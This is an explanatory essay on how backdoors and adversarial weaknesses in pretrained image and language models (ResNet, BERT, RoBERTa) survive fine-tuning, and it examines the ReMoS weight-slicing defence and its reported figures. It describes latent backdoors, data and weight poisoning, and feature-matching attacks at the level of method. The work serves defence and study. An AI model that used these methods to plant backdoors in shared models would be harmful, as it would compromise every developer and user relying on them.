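# Reducing inherited backdoors and adversarial weaknesses when fine-tuning a pretrained model

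## Why fine-tuning leaves a pretrained model's defects in place

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a numerical weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Training a large network takes a lot of data and computing. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google's InceptionV3, a 48-layer image classifier, needed about 1.28 million labelled images and two weeks on eight graphics processors. This initial training on a large, general dataset is called pretraining. Most developers skip it and download a network that someone else has pretrained, replace its output layer with one that fits their own task, and continue training on a small dataset. This last step is called fine-tuning. Security researchers who study this practice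 call the pretrained network the teacher and the network built from it the student.

Fine-tuning a pretrained model takes much less data than training from scratch. Wang and colleagues started from VGG-Face, a public face-recognition network, and built a student model to recognise 65 faces using only ten photographs of each person. The student classified 93.47% of test images correctly, while the same architecture with random starting weights did little better than guessing.

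But the student also starts with the faults in the teacher's weights. The two that matter here are backdoors and weakness to adversarial examples. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately planted in a model. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, such as a small sticker in the corner of an image or a rare word in a sentence. An adversarial example is an ordinary input altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Ordinary training produces models with this weakness, so a teacher that nobody has tampered with has it too. *ReMoS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the term defect inheritance for cases where inputs that mislead the teacher also mislead the student, and proposes copying only part of the teacher as a remedy. It compares the problem to a bug in a shared software library, which ends up in every application that imports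 the library.

### What the attacker can reach

The attacker's advantage is that the teacher is public, even though the student stays on its owner's server. In the threat model of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker has full read access to the teacher, full write access, or both. Read access is enough to create adversarial examples, since the attacker can download the weights and compute the examples from them. A backdoor requires write access, because the attacker has to change the weights and then get developers to use the changed copy, for example by publishing it as an improved version of a well-known model. The attacker cannot see or alter the student or its training data in either case, but does know roughly what the student is for.

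The defender is the student's developer, who knows nothing about how the teacher was made. She has a small dataset of her own that she trusts, and she controls how she trains the student.

Individual attacks make further assumptions. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which teacher the student came from and which of its layers the developer left unchanged, and they argue that tutorials from the large machine-learning platforms reveal both. They also found ways to identify the teacher from a few queries to the student. Among attacks that tamper with the pretrained model, *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (2018) showed early on that a tampered component can compromise the system around it even when the attacker has little prior knowledge of the data used for tuning.

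### Adversarial examples computed on the teacher

How someone can attack a fine-tuned model (the student) without seeing it depends on how much of the pretrained model (the teacher) it keeps. Wang and colleagues distinguish three practices. The developer may freeze every layer except the new output layer, freeze the first K layers and train the rest, or freeze nothing, which is full fine-tuning and requires the most data.

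Suppose that the first K layers are frozen. The attacker takes a source image, say of a cat, and a target image of a dog, and runs the dog through the public teacher to record the outputs of layer K. Then the attacker adjusts the cat image until it produces nearly the same outputs at layer K, while keeping the visible change below a fixed budget:

minimise D( T_K(x′), T_K(x_target) ), subject to d(x′, x_source) < P

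Here T_K is the teacher up to layer K, D measures the distance between two sets of features, d measures how different the altered image looks from the original, and P is the budget. Each layer of such a network receives only the previous layer's output. If the match at layer K were perfect, the student would give the cat the same label as the dog, whatever weights its later layers had learned. In practice the budget prevents a perfect match, so the attack brings the two sets of features as close together as it can.

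This version needs an image from the attacker's target class. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) describes an attack that doesn't. The student's new output layer scores each class by taking a weighted sum of the neurons in the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. The attacker crafts an input that drives one penultimate neuron to a very large value, 1,000 in the paper's algorithm, and holds the others at zero or below. The model then predicts whichever class gives that neuron the largest weight, even if the weights differ only slightly. With two classes whose weights for the neuron are 0.02 and 0.01, an activation of 1,000 gives scores of 20 and 10, and the softmax assigns the first class a probability above 99.99%.

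Retraining the output layer does not stop this attack, which works for almost any set of output weights. The attacker doesn't know which class a given neuron will trigger, but can try the neurons one at a time. VGG-Face has 4,096 neurons at the layer the attack targets. The same crafted inputs can be reused against every student built on the same frozen teacher. Rezaei and Liu also found that students remained vulnerable when they rejected low-confidence answers or had an extra "none of these" class. Their face experiments start from a blank image, which fits an attacker trying to pass a login check better than one who has to hide the attack in a photograph.

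*Headless Horseman* (2020) describes attacks that use only the victim's feature extractor, with no knowledge of its output layer or list of classes. They lowered the accuracy of a small image classifier by over 40%. For text, Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, attacked students built on the public language models GloVe and BERT. Success rates ranged from 97% on two-class film reviews to 39% for one of the attacks on a fake-news detector, and fine-tuning the teacher's weights did not stop the attacks. Inheritance explains only part of this success, because the attacks exploit features such as article length, which a student can learn from its own biased training data as easily as from the teacher, and because the attacker can query the student a limited number of times.

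The image attacks work only if the student's early layers still compute roughly what the teacher's did. Freezing those layers guarantees this but isn't necessary. In *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out that the matched features stay similar if the early layers are only slightly tuned. *Federated and Transfer Learning*, a survey by Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2022), reports that inputs made on the teacher also mislead students whose every layer was trained. Whether the early layers stay similar enough under full fine-tuning depends on how far it moves the weights.

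### Why an unused weight hardly moves

Take a neuron j that receives signals from neurons i in the layer below. Its output is

z_j = Σ_i w_ij · a_i,  a_j = max(0, z_j)

where a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_ij is the weight of the connection. The max is the common ReLU function, which outputs zero whenever z_j is negative. Training computes a loss L, which measures how wrong the student is on a batch of examples, and moves each weight against its gradient. By the chain rule the gradient for one example is

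∂L/∂w_ij = a_i · δ_j

with δ_j = ∂L/∂z_j, the error that reaches neuron j from above. The gradient is a product, so it vanishes if either factor does. If neuron i is silent on every example in the student's dataset, then a_i is zero each time and the loss exerts no pull on any weight that leaves it. The same happens if neuron j is silent, since a ReLU neuron at zero passes no error back. And once the student fits its data well, the errors are small everywhere.

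A backdoor can survive fine-tuning if it relies on neurons in the pretrained model that respond to the trigger and little else. The developer's clean data never contain the trigger, so these neurons stay inactive throughout fine-tuning. The weights leading out of them are therefore not corrected, and the trigger can still activate the backdoor afterward.

One force does act on silent weights. Most training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to discourage extreme values. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, a weight with zero gradient follows

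w ← (1 − ηλ) · w

and after T steps a fraction (1 − ηλ)^T of it remains. Zhang and colleagues trained their students for 30,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.01 for the methods that fine-tune first. If we assume a weight decay of 0.0001, a typical value, each step removes one millionth of the weight, and about 97% of it is left at the end. Many recipes also use momentum, which adds a running sum of past steps to the current one. At the usual setting of 0.9 this multiplies the effective step by ten, and about 74% remains.

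At 74%, most of the weight remains, but this figure is sensitive to the assumed weight decay. A weight decay of 0.0005 is also common, and with momentum it would leave only 22%. The losses also compound when a signal passes through several silent weights in series, so five weights at 74% each transmit about 22% of the original signal. A long run with strong decay could therefore weaken a backdoor even if the student is never trained on a trigger. Fine-tuning runs on small datasets are often much shorter than 30,000 steps, which helps the attacker.

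The argument is clearest for neurons that never fire on the fine-tuning data, but many real neurons fire occasionally. If a neuron fires on one image in a hundred, fine-tuning still occasionally updates its outgoing weights. A silent neuron can also start firing when the layers below it change. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image, a filter that responds to a trigger in the corner will usually respond to something elsewhere too. The optimiser also matters. Plain gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradient, but Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so a weight with a tiny gradient can move about as far as any other.

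Language models offer one case where the gradient is exactly zero. They store a separate list of numbers, an embedding, for each entry in their vocabulary. If the trigger is a rare word that never occurs in the student's data, its embedding gets no gradient, and Adam's rescaling has no effect.

The argument is looser for adversarial examples, because they don't depend on a particular set of weights staying unchanged. The attacker needs the student's features to stay close to the teacher's, even on inputs unlike the student's data, and small weight changes make that likely. Zhang and colleagues compared the weights before and after training and found that the ratio of new to old was mostly around 1.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. This fits the gradient argument but doesn't really test it, because they did not separate the inactive weights from the active ones, and a modest learning rate would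 keep both near their starting values.

### How much gets through

Two measures of inheritance are in use. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the student puts in the class the attacker chose. The defect inheritance rate (DIR), which Zhang and colleagues use, is broader. It takes a set D_M of malicious inputs prepared from the teacher and counts how many the student gets wrong in any way:

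DIR = share of (x̃, y) in D_M for which f(x̃) ≠ y

where x̃ is the malicious input, y its correct label and f the student. A triggered image of a dog that the student labels as a cat counts towards DIR even if the attacker wanted "horse"; it does not count towards ASR. In a task with only two classes the difference disappears, provided that the triggers go on inputs from the class the attacker isn't aiming for.

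Read literally, the formula also counts images that the student gets wrong without any attack, but Zhang and colleagues appear to have left those out. Students trained from random weights reached on average only 0.58 of the accuracy of fine-tuned ones, so they must have misclassified at least 42% of ordinary images. Yet they had the lowest DIR of any method, lower even than ReMoS, whose DIR was about a quarter of that for fine-tuning. This is possible only if the malicious set excludes images that such a student gets wrong anyway.

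The same paper uses relative DIR to compare methods across tasks. This is the ratio of a method's DIR to that of ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over tasks, so ordinary fine-tuning scores 1. If a method lowers DIR from 80% to 20% on one task and from 40% to 20% on another, the ratios are 0.25 and 0.5, and the relative DIR is 0.375.

For ordinary fine-tuning itself they report seven inheritance rates, one for each kind of attack.

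| Field | Defect | How the attacker makes the malicious inputs | Inheritance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | Adversarial | Drive the penultimate layer (the attack of Rezaei and Liu) | 58.01% |
| Images | Adversarial | Activate as many internal neurons as possible | 52.58% |
| Images | Backdoor | Latent backdoor in the teacher, trigger on the image | 72.91% |
| Text | Adversarial | Swap words greedily | 64.86% |
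| Text | Adversarial | Rank words by importance, replace the top ones | 94.73% |
| Text | Backdoor | Poison the training data | 96.72% |
| Text | Backdoor | Poison the weights directly | 97.85% |

The image students came from ResNet18 and ResNet50, two standard image networks with 11 and 25 million weights, and the text students from BERT and its relative RoBERTa. The two text backdoor figures match the averages, over both models, of the rates printed in the paper. For the adversarial text attacks, the paper breaks down only the average of the two figures, 79.80% overall. This is consistent with the stated 64.86% and 94.73%, but isn't enough to confirm either figure individually.

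The image figures are less clear. The paper's table gives 58.01% for the penultimate-layer attack, but its text gives an average of 75.50% for the same attack on fine-tuned students. The paper does not say which models or datasets either average covers. It plots ten cases, five datasets on each of two networks, and notes that ResNet50 students generally inherit less. So 58.01% may be the average over all ten cases and 75.50% the average for ResNet18 alone, which would put ResNet50 at about 40.5%. But the paper also reports that eight of the ten cases exceed 50%, so two of the ResNet50 datasets would have to average below about 26%, which is possible but leaves little margin. Alternatively, 75.50% may cover only the ResNet18 datasets that were also tested with the neuron-activating attack, since the figure appears in a comparison with that attack. The figures for the neuron-activating attack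 also differ slightly, with 52.58% in the table and 51.92% in the text. For the penultimate-layer attack, it seems safest to say that well over half of the malicious inputs carried over, and more on the smaller network.

Among the neuron-activating attacks, the method of choosing neurons mattered. Inputs that targeted the neurons already most active carried over at an average rate of 59.85%, compared with 40.14% for inputs built around the ten strongest neurons. Zhang and colleagues suspect that disturbances in middle layers partly fade as they pass through later layers, which would explain why targeting the penultimate layer works better.

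The text rates are higher, and the paper suggests two possible reasons. A trigger word stands out more than a patch of pixels does, and BERT's 110 million weights leave more room to hide a backdoor. In half of the text backdoor tests, the attacker poisons the same dataset that the developer later trains on, although the stated threat model rules out that access. This matters little. With data poisoning, the rates average 97.4% when the attacker and developer use the same dataset and 96.1% when the attacker has to use a different one.

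The concern is greater for the adversarial text attacks, all of which assume the developer's own dataset. Rezaei and Liu note that adversarial examples often carry over between models trained separately, so part of the 64.86% and 94.73% might appear even without a shared teacher. For images, students trained from scratch provide a baseline for this effect. Text has no such baseline, because methods other than fine-tuning and pruning were judged unable to reach reasonable accuracy there.

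### How deep the retraining goes

If defects persist because fine-tuning leaves weights unchanged, then training more layers should remove more of them. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the latent backdoor, has the clearest experiment on this. A latent backdoor links its trigger to the teacher's internal features, whereas an ordinary backdoor links it to an output class and breaks when the developer replaces the output layer. The attacker picks a person whom the teacher doesn't yet recognise but a future student might, and collects a few photographs of them. The attacker then creates a trigger pattern whose features at some internal layer resemble the target's, and retrains the teacher so that any face with the trigger produces the target's features at that layer. Finally, the attacker restores the original output layer, so that no output class refers to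 the target. The backdoor has no effect until a developer adds the target as a class.

When the developer kept the layers up to the one with the planted backdoor frozen during fine-tuning, Yao and colleagues' attack succeeded 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% of the time on traffic signs, faces and irises. The attack used at most 50 images of the target.

Yao and colleagues then varied the number of frozen layers, using the 16-layer VGG-Face network with a backdoor planted at layer 14 and a student model trained on images of 65 people. The attack success rate fell to 0% when training included any layer before layer 14. However, accuracy on clean images also fell as more layers were trained on the same dataset, because the student began to overfit. A developer also can't know which layer contains the backdoor. Yao and colleagues suggest that she could try the attack on the downloaded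 teacher model, find the earliest layer at which it succeeds, and train from that layer onward. In their trials, the attack was considerably weaker when they planted it in earlier layers, but they expect that an attacker with more data and computing power could target earlier layers successfully. The developer might then have to train the whole network.

A result from Zhang and colleagues seems to contradict this. They say they followed the latent-backdoor set-up, and they fine-tuned their student models in full, but 72.91% of the triggered images were still misclassified.

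Part of the gap may come from how the two metrics are defined. ASR counts only the images that the trigger sends to the target class, while DIR counts any wrong answer the trigger causes. A damaged backdoor that scatters images over random classes would therefore have a low ASR but a high DIR. The high DIR does not seem to result merely from the logo covering part of the picture, since students trained from scratch had a far lower rate on the same kind of input.

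The backdoors were also planted differently. Zhang and colleagues stamped a logo on some training images, gave them wrong labels and tuned a ResNet50 on the result. They describe no step that matches features at one chosen layer, so their backdoor may be closer to ordinary data poisoning. The original attack depends on a precise match at a single layer and on a carefully computed pattern; randomly generated patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time in the traffic-sign test. Such a backdoor could be fragile once the layers beneath it change. The gradient argument also gives little reason to expect it to survive, because the trigger is designed to excite the same neurons as the target person's face, and those neurons are active during fine-tuning because the student's training data contain many images of that face.

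A third difference is how much the student had left to learn. In the ResNet50 experiment, the attacker tuned the teacher on data similar to the student's. The student therefore began close to a solution, so its errors were small from the start, which kept the gradients small in every layer. The VGG-Face teacher, by contrast, had returned to its original output layer and list of celebrities before release.

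Neither paper changes one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so the cause remains open. I think the difference in how the backdoors were planted is the most likely cause, with the choice of score contributing. A developer can't count on training every layer to remove a backdoor, since it wiped out one carefully matched backdoor but left a cruder one largely working. Attackers can also optimise a backdoor to withstand retraining. Discarding all of the teacher's weights removes the defects they carried, but on the small image datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, it lost about 42% of the accuracy that fine-tuning achieves.

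## Copying only the weights the new task uses: the ReMoS method

ReMoS, short for relevant model slicing, is meant to keep the accuracy gained by copying a teacher without also copying its defects. The student starts with most of the teacher's weights and zeros for the rest, and the developer then fine-tunes it as usual. Zhang and colleagues reason that a public teacher has learned enough for many tasks, while any one student needs only part of what it learned. The weights a student doesn't need add nothing to its accuracy, but they may still carry a backdoor or help an adversarial example work.

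### From program slices to model slices

The idea comes from program slicing in software engineering. A program slice is the subset of a program's statements that matter for a particular result. To compute one, an engineer picks a test input and a statement of interest, and a tool keeps every statement that affects or could affect the chosen statement when the program runs on that input. Engineers use slices to debug programs and to decide which tests to run first.

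Zhang and colleagues give the example of a library function with two inputs, a and b, in which one line divides by b and crashes if b is zero. An application may need only the function's final value, w, and only for inputs where the division doesn't affect w. The slice for such an input leaves out the division, so a developer who copies the slice gets the same w without the crash.

For a neural network, they define a relevant slice as the subset of weights that matter more for the developer's data than for other data. The ideal slice would satisfy

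maximise over w ⊂ w_T:  Σ ( 1[f(x; train(w)) = y] + 1[f(x̃; train(w)) = y] )

where w_T is the full set of teacher weights, train(w) is the student that results from fine-tuning the subset w, x is an ordinary input, x̃ is its malicious version and y is the correct label. The symbol 1[…] equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The developer can't solve this directly. She has no malicious inputs, and she would have to fine-tune a student for every candidate subset.

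The analogy with programs is also imprecise. A tool can trace which lines of code affect w, and lines outside the slice don't affect it at all. In a network, nearly every weight affects nearly every output a little, so ReMoS has to estimate how relevant each weight is.

### Four steps, with a small example

ReMoS starts by running the developer's dataset through the teacher and counting how often each neuron is active. Software testers have a measure called statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that a set of tests executes. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) traces its neural counterpart, neuron coverage, to a testing tool called DeepXplore. Neuron coverage is normally the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. ReMoS uses a count for each neuron instead:

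c(k,i) = Σ over x in D_S of 1[h(k,i) > α]

Here D_S is the developer's dataset, h(k,i) is the activation of neuron i in layer k on input x, and α is the activation threshold. A weight that joins neuron i in layer k−1 to neuron j in layer k gets the sum of the two neurons' counts:

C(w) = c(k−1,i) + c(k,j)

The next step combines coverage with the size of the weight. The two quantities have very different ranges. In ResNet18, weight magnitudes run from 10⁻¹² to 1.02, while coverage on a dataset of indoor scenes runs from 0 to 5,374. ReMoS therefore sorts all the weights of the model twice in ascending order, once by coverage and once by magnitude, and subtracts one position from the other:

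score(w) = rank(C(w)) − rank(|w|)

A high score means that the developer's data use the weight often and that the weight is small. In the third step, ReMoS keeps the weights whose score exceeds a threshold t_θ and changes all others to zero. The threshold is set so that the slice contains a chosen fraction θ of the model. The fourth step is ordinary fine-tuning.

Take six weights, of which ReMoS is to keep four.

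| Magnitude | Coverage | Coverage rank | Magnitude rank | Score | ReMoS | Magnitude pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 6 | −4 | reset | keep |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 4 | keep | drop |
| 0.5 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | keep | keep |
| 0.05 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | keep | drop |
| 0.7 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 0 | keep | keep |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | reset | keep |

ReMoS resets the weights 0.9 and 0.2. Magnitude pruning, a common way to shrink networks, drops the smallest weights regardless of their coverage, so it would remove 0.05 and 0.1. The weight of 0.2 has the lowest coverage, but it still scores better than 0.9 because it is so much smaller. The weight of 0.7 survives despite its size because its coverage is so high.

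Zhang and colleagues do not specify how much of the teacher ReMoS resets. They write only that the slice is a large portion of the teacher, and they give no value for θ or α. Zhang (2022) released *ReMoS-artifact*, which contains code and logs for reproducing the image experiments, the training times and the text backdoor results. In *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the public code as a baseline for their own method. They report that it removed only 10% of the weights of ResNet18 (about 1.1 million) and 3% of those of ResNet50 (about 750,000).

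With so few removals, the score picks out an extreme group. Suppose that the two rankings were unrelated, and express each rank as a fraction of the total. The share of weights whose magnitude rank exceeds their coverage rank by more than t is then

(1 − t)² / 2

and setting this to 3% gives t ≈ 0.755. Every reset weight would then be among the largest 25% of the model and also among the least covered 25%. With 10% removed, t is about 0.55, and the limits loosen to roughly the largest 45% and the least covered 45%. The real rankings are surely related to some degree, so these figures are only a guide.

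Coverage on the indoor scenes takes at most 5,375 different values, while ResNet18 has 11 million weights, so on average about two thousand weights share each value. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they order tied weights in the ranking, and if many weights have zero coverage, that order could decide which of them survive. They also give formulas only for fully connected layers. In a convolutional layer, a natural choice is to count each channel (one feature map, with the weights that produce it) as a neuron. All nine weights of a 3×3 filter between two channels would then have the same coverage and differ in rank only because of their size.

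### Why large, rarely used weights are the suspects

A large weight strongly affects the teacher's output whenever the neuron feeding into it fires, so it probably serves some purpose. If the developer's data rarely involve that weight, its purpose probably lies outside the student's task. It may help to recognise a class the student doesn't have, in which case the student loses little without it, or it may be part of a backdoor. A backdoor's trigger usually covers only a small part of the input but has to outweigh all the evidence for the correct class, which is easier with large weights.

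A tiny, rarely used weight could also belong to a backdoor, but it passes on so little signal that resetting it would change little. Zhang and colleagues express the trade-off as choosing the slice that maximises the student's accuracy minus the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the slice. Resetting one weight of 0.9 lowers that sum as much as resetting nine weights of 0.1.

Low coverage also matters because, by the gradient argument in the previous section, ordinary fine-tuning would have left rarely used weights close to their original values.

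### Whether the reset weights grow back

ReMoS sets the irrelevant weights to zero, and some may stay there during fine-tuning, although the abstract of Zhang and colleagues describes them as "retrained from scratch". If the neuron that feeds into a reset weight never fires on the developer's data, the weight gets no gradient, and weight decay doesn't change a weight that is already zero. The weight therefore stays at zero unless changes in earlier layers cause the neuron to start firing.

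If the two neurons a weight connects fire together on one image in a hundred, the weight's average gradient is only about a hundredth of what it would be if they fired together on every image with the same error. The rest of the network keeps nearly all the teacher's useful weights, so it fits the data quickly and the errors shrink. A ReLU neuron can also lose all its incoming weights. Unless it has a positive bias, it then outputs zero and passes no error back, so those weights can't regrow.

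In the image networks, most of the reset weights probably stay near zero, so "retrained from scratch" overstates how much they change. This makes ReMoS closer to pruning the teacher before fine-tuning than to retraining part of it. Zhang and colleagues' plot of the ratio of new weights to old could test this, since a reset weight that stayed at zero would have a ratio of zero. But they discuss the distribution only as a whole, noting that far fewer weights need large changes with ReMoS than with training from random weights.

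Language models may behave differently if the developer uses Adam, because its rescaling can turn small gradients into full-sized steps. Each step moves a weight by at most about the learning rate. Over 6,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.00002, a common value for BERT, a reset weight could therefore move by up to about 0.12 if its gradient kept the same sign. Most of BERT's weights are smaller than that. Even then, the new value would come from clean data, which would not train the student to respond to the trigger again.

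### Results on images

Zhang and colleagues tested ReMoS on ResNet18 and ResNet50, using datasets of indoor scenes, birds, flowers, human actions and dog breeds with 40 to 200 classes each. For adversarial examples aimed at the penultimate layer, the relative DIR was 0.25 on ResNet18 and 0.22 on ResNet50, so ReMoS removed roughly three quarters of the inherited errors. The students lost less than 2% of their accuracy. In many cases their DIR was close to that of students trained from random weights, which kept only 58% of the accuracy.

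Adversarial examples that activate many internal neurons were harder to stop, with a relative DIR of 0.37 on ResNet18 with two of the datasets. ReMoS did best against the image backdoors, with a relative DIR of 0.14 on ResNet50. Ordinary fine-tuning left 72.91% of triggered images misclassified, so the ReMoS student still misclassified about one in ten.

Comparing ReMoS with magnitude pruning helps show which weights matter. In this baseline, the developer fine-tunes the whole teacher and then removes the smallest 80% of the weights.

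| Defect | Relative DIR, ReMoS | Relative DIR, magnitude pruning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images, penultimate-layer attack | 0.25 (ResNet18), 0.22 (ResNet50) | 1.06 |
| Images, backdoor | 0.14 | about 0.86 |
| Text, backdoor by data poisoning | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Text, backdoor by weight poisoning | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Text, adversarial | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The 0.86 is the average rate for pruning (62.61%) divided by the average rate for fine-tuning (72.91%). On ResNet50, removing 80% of the weights barely weakened the backdoor, while ReMoS removed about 3% and eliminated most of it. The number of weights removed can't explain this difference. The timing might explain some of it, because ReMoS resets weights before fine-tuning and the student then has 30,000 steps to adapt.

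DELTA-R and Renofeation, two baselines that train a randomly initialised student to imitate the teacher's features, were less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. DELTA, which starts from a copy of the teacher and trains it to keep similar features, inherited more of the teacher's weaknesses than fine-tuning did, with rates above 75% on ResNet18. This fits the previous section's explanation of adversarial inheritance, since the attacks depend on the student's features resembling the teacher's.

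Qi and colleagues got weaker results when they ran ReMoS again. They tested adversarial examples on the same two networks and five datasets.

| Network | Method | Accuracy | DIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | Fine-tuning | 80% | 79% |
| ResNet18 | ReMoS | 74% | 40% |
| ResNet50 | Fine-tuning | 85% | 66% |
| ResNet50 | ReMoS | 82% | 19% |

Dividing the average rates gives a ratio of 0.51 for ResNet18 and 0.29 for ResNet50, compared with the published 0.25 and 0.22. Accuracy also fell more than in the original results, with a drop of six points on ResNet18. Qi and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but they used the public code and looked for the cause of the gap. They attribute it to Dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. They say the original experiments added Dropout layers during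 fine-tuning and theirs did not.

When they added these Dropout layers to ResNet18, the inherited error rate fell from 79% to 44% with ordinary fine-tuning and from 40% to 20% with ReMoS. So Dropout removed nearly half of the inherited errors without any slicing. The ReMoS rate was still 0.45 times the ordinary fine-tuning rate, well above the published ratio of 0.25.

One possible explanation is that Zhang and colleagues used Dropout for ReMoS but not for the fine-tuned students. Dividing Qi and colleagues' 20% with Dropout by their 79% without it gives 0.25, exactly the published value. In one passage, Zhang and colleagues also give an average of 75.50% for fine-tuning, which is closer to 79% than to 44%. The match could still be a coincidence, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention Dropout when they describe how they trained the ReMoS students. If this explanation is right, slicing alone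 roughly halves adversarial inheritance on ResNet18, and Dropout accounts for the rest of the published reduction.

The rerun did not include backdoors, so it neither supports nor weakens the figure of 0.14.

### Results on text

For text, Zhang and colleagues tested ReMoS on BERT and RoBERTa. In the backdoor tests, the models classify film reviews as positive or negative, using short excerpts from the SST-2 dataset and full-length reviews from IMDB. The average relative DIR was 0.50 for backdoors planted by poisoning the training data and 0.39 for those planted by poisoning the weights directly. Individual results varied widely. Each cell below gives the DIR after ordinary fine-tuning, then the DIR with ReMoS.

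| Model | Attacker's data | Developer's data | Data poisoning | Weight poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | SST-2 | SST-2 | 100% to 39.09% | 100% to 29.82% |
| BERT | IMDB | IMDB | 96.11% to 61.73% | 96.15% to 37.72% |
| BERT | SST-2 | IMDB | 100% to 74.67% | 100% to 61.48% |
| BERT | IMDB | SST-2 | 96.17% to 27.71% | 96.22% to 21.55% |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | SST-2 | 100% to 29.82% | 100% to 24.94% |
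| RoBERTa | IMDB | IMDB | 93.52% to 70.19% | 96.53% to 85.91% |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | IMDB | 99.88% to 24.14% | 100% to 30.83% |
| RoBERTa | IMDB | SST-2 | 88.15% to 61.26% | 93.93% to 18.07% |

In the best case, the DIR fell to 18.07%. The same student misclassified about 10% of ordinary reviews, which have no trigger, so the trigger had lost most of its effect. In the worst case, 85.91% of the triggered reviews still fooled the student. A developer who doesn't know how the attacker planted the backdoor can't tell which case applies to her model.

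The relative DIR seems to depend on the developer's own data. Averaged over both models and both kinds of poisoning, it was 0.33 when the developer trained on SST-2 and 0.57 when she trained on IMDB. One reason could be that IMDB's longer reviews activate more of the teacher's neurons, so fewer weights look unused. But this is a guess from sixteen results, and Zhang and colleagues report each as a single value, with no spread over repeated runs.

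ReMoS lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 points with data poisoning and 2.7 points with weight poisoning. The largest drop was 4.86 points, for RoBERTa with poisoned data and IMDB as both the teacher's and the student's dataset. That student still misclassified 70.19% of the triggered reviews.

The adversarial tests used SST-2 and QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The average DIR fell from 79.80% to about 48%, a relative DIR of 0.60, and accuracy fell by about 1%. ReMoS did best with RoBERTa on QNLI, where the DIR fell from 74.02% to 36.36%, and worst with BERT on SST-2, where it fell from 85.30% to 62.23%. Magnitude pruning did fairly well here too, with a relative DIR of 0.76 and no loss of accuracy on average.

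### Running time, and where the reset weights lie

ReMoS adds little time to fine-tuning. Counting activations requires one pass through the developer's dataset, which Zhang and colleagues say takes several minutes. Ranking the weights and selecting the slice takes less than a minute on ResNet18 and about three minutes on ResNet50. Students then reached their best accuracy about as fast as with ordinary fine-tuning, within 50 minutes on the indoor scenes and 100 minutes on the birds. Training from random weights took considerably longer.

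Zhang and colleagues also found that deeper layers lost more weights, and that the weights they lost were larger. They suggest this is because deep layers usually handle high-level features, which may be less relevant to the student's task, and because some of these weights may contribute a lot to the defects.

That explanation is plausible, but the plot behind it is weaker evidence than it seems. Its values run into the thousands, and no single weight in ResNet18 exceeds 1.02, so the plot must show the total magnitude removed from each layer. The last four convolutional layers hold about three quarters of the network's weights, so even resetting weights at random would remove most of the total from the deepest layers. A better test would measure the share of each layer's weights that ReMoS reset.

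### Do the defects sit in weights the task doesn't use?

The image backdoor result is the best evidence for the assumption behind ReMoS. Resetting about 3% of ResNet50's weights removed most of the backdoor and reduced accuracy by less than 2%, so those weights apparently mattered much more to the backdoor than to the task. But the small loss of accuracy shows only that the student could do without them after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues expect a fast fine-tuning phase to restore the accuracy, so the task may have relied on some of those weights until fine-tuning compensated for their loss. Measuring the student's accuracy right after the reset, with only a new output layer trained, would show whether it did.

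More seriously, no baseline resets as many weights as ReMoS but picks them at random, or picks the largest regardless of coverage. Zeroing hundreds of thousands of large weights disturbs a network's features regardless of where the defects are, and later training adapts those features to the student's task. If resetting large weights at random worked equally well, coverage would contribute nothing. The magnitude-pruning baseline doesn't test this because it removes small weights.

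This matters most for adversarial examples. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues say that the student inherits defects because its decision boundary, the dividing line between its classes, resembles the teacher's. If so, anything that moves the boundary enough should help, even if the weakness isn't in unused weights. Dropout, which doesn't select weights by relevance, greatly lowered inheritance in the rerun by Qi and colleagues.

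One of Zhang and colleagues' own results also counts against the assumption that the weakness lies mainly in the unused part of the teacher. Adversarial inputs aimed at the most active neurons carried over more often than those aimed at inactive neurons. If the assumption were right, the inputs aimed at inactive neurons should have carried over best.

ReMoS should remove less of a backdoor when the attacker trained it on the developer's own dataset, because more of the backdoor should then be in weights the developer's task uses. The text results allow a rough test, in which the relative DIR averages 0.49 when attacker and developer use the same data and 0.41 when they don't. The difference is in the expected direction but small. It depends heavily on RoBERTa with IMDB as the developer's data, and it is reversed for BERT with IMDB.

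Even if the assumption is correct, coverage may be a poor measure of which neurons a task uses. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 25 metrics on 100 image classifiers and found that raising coverage did not make the networks more robust. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that tests designed to raise coverage were less effective than gradient-based methods. Both studies examined whether high coverage makes a good set of tests, whereas ReMoS uses coverage only to identify the neurons a task uses, so they don't directly refute ReMoS. Qi and colleagues argue that coverage identifies relevant weights too imprecisely, so ReMoS removes too few weights.

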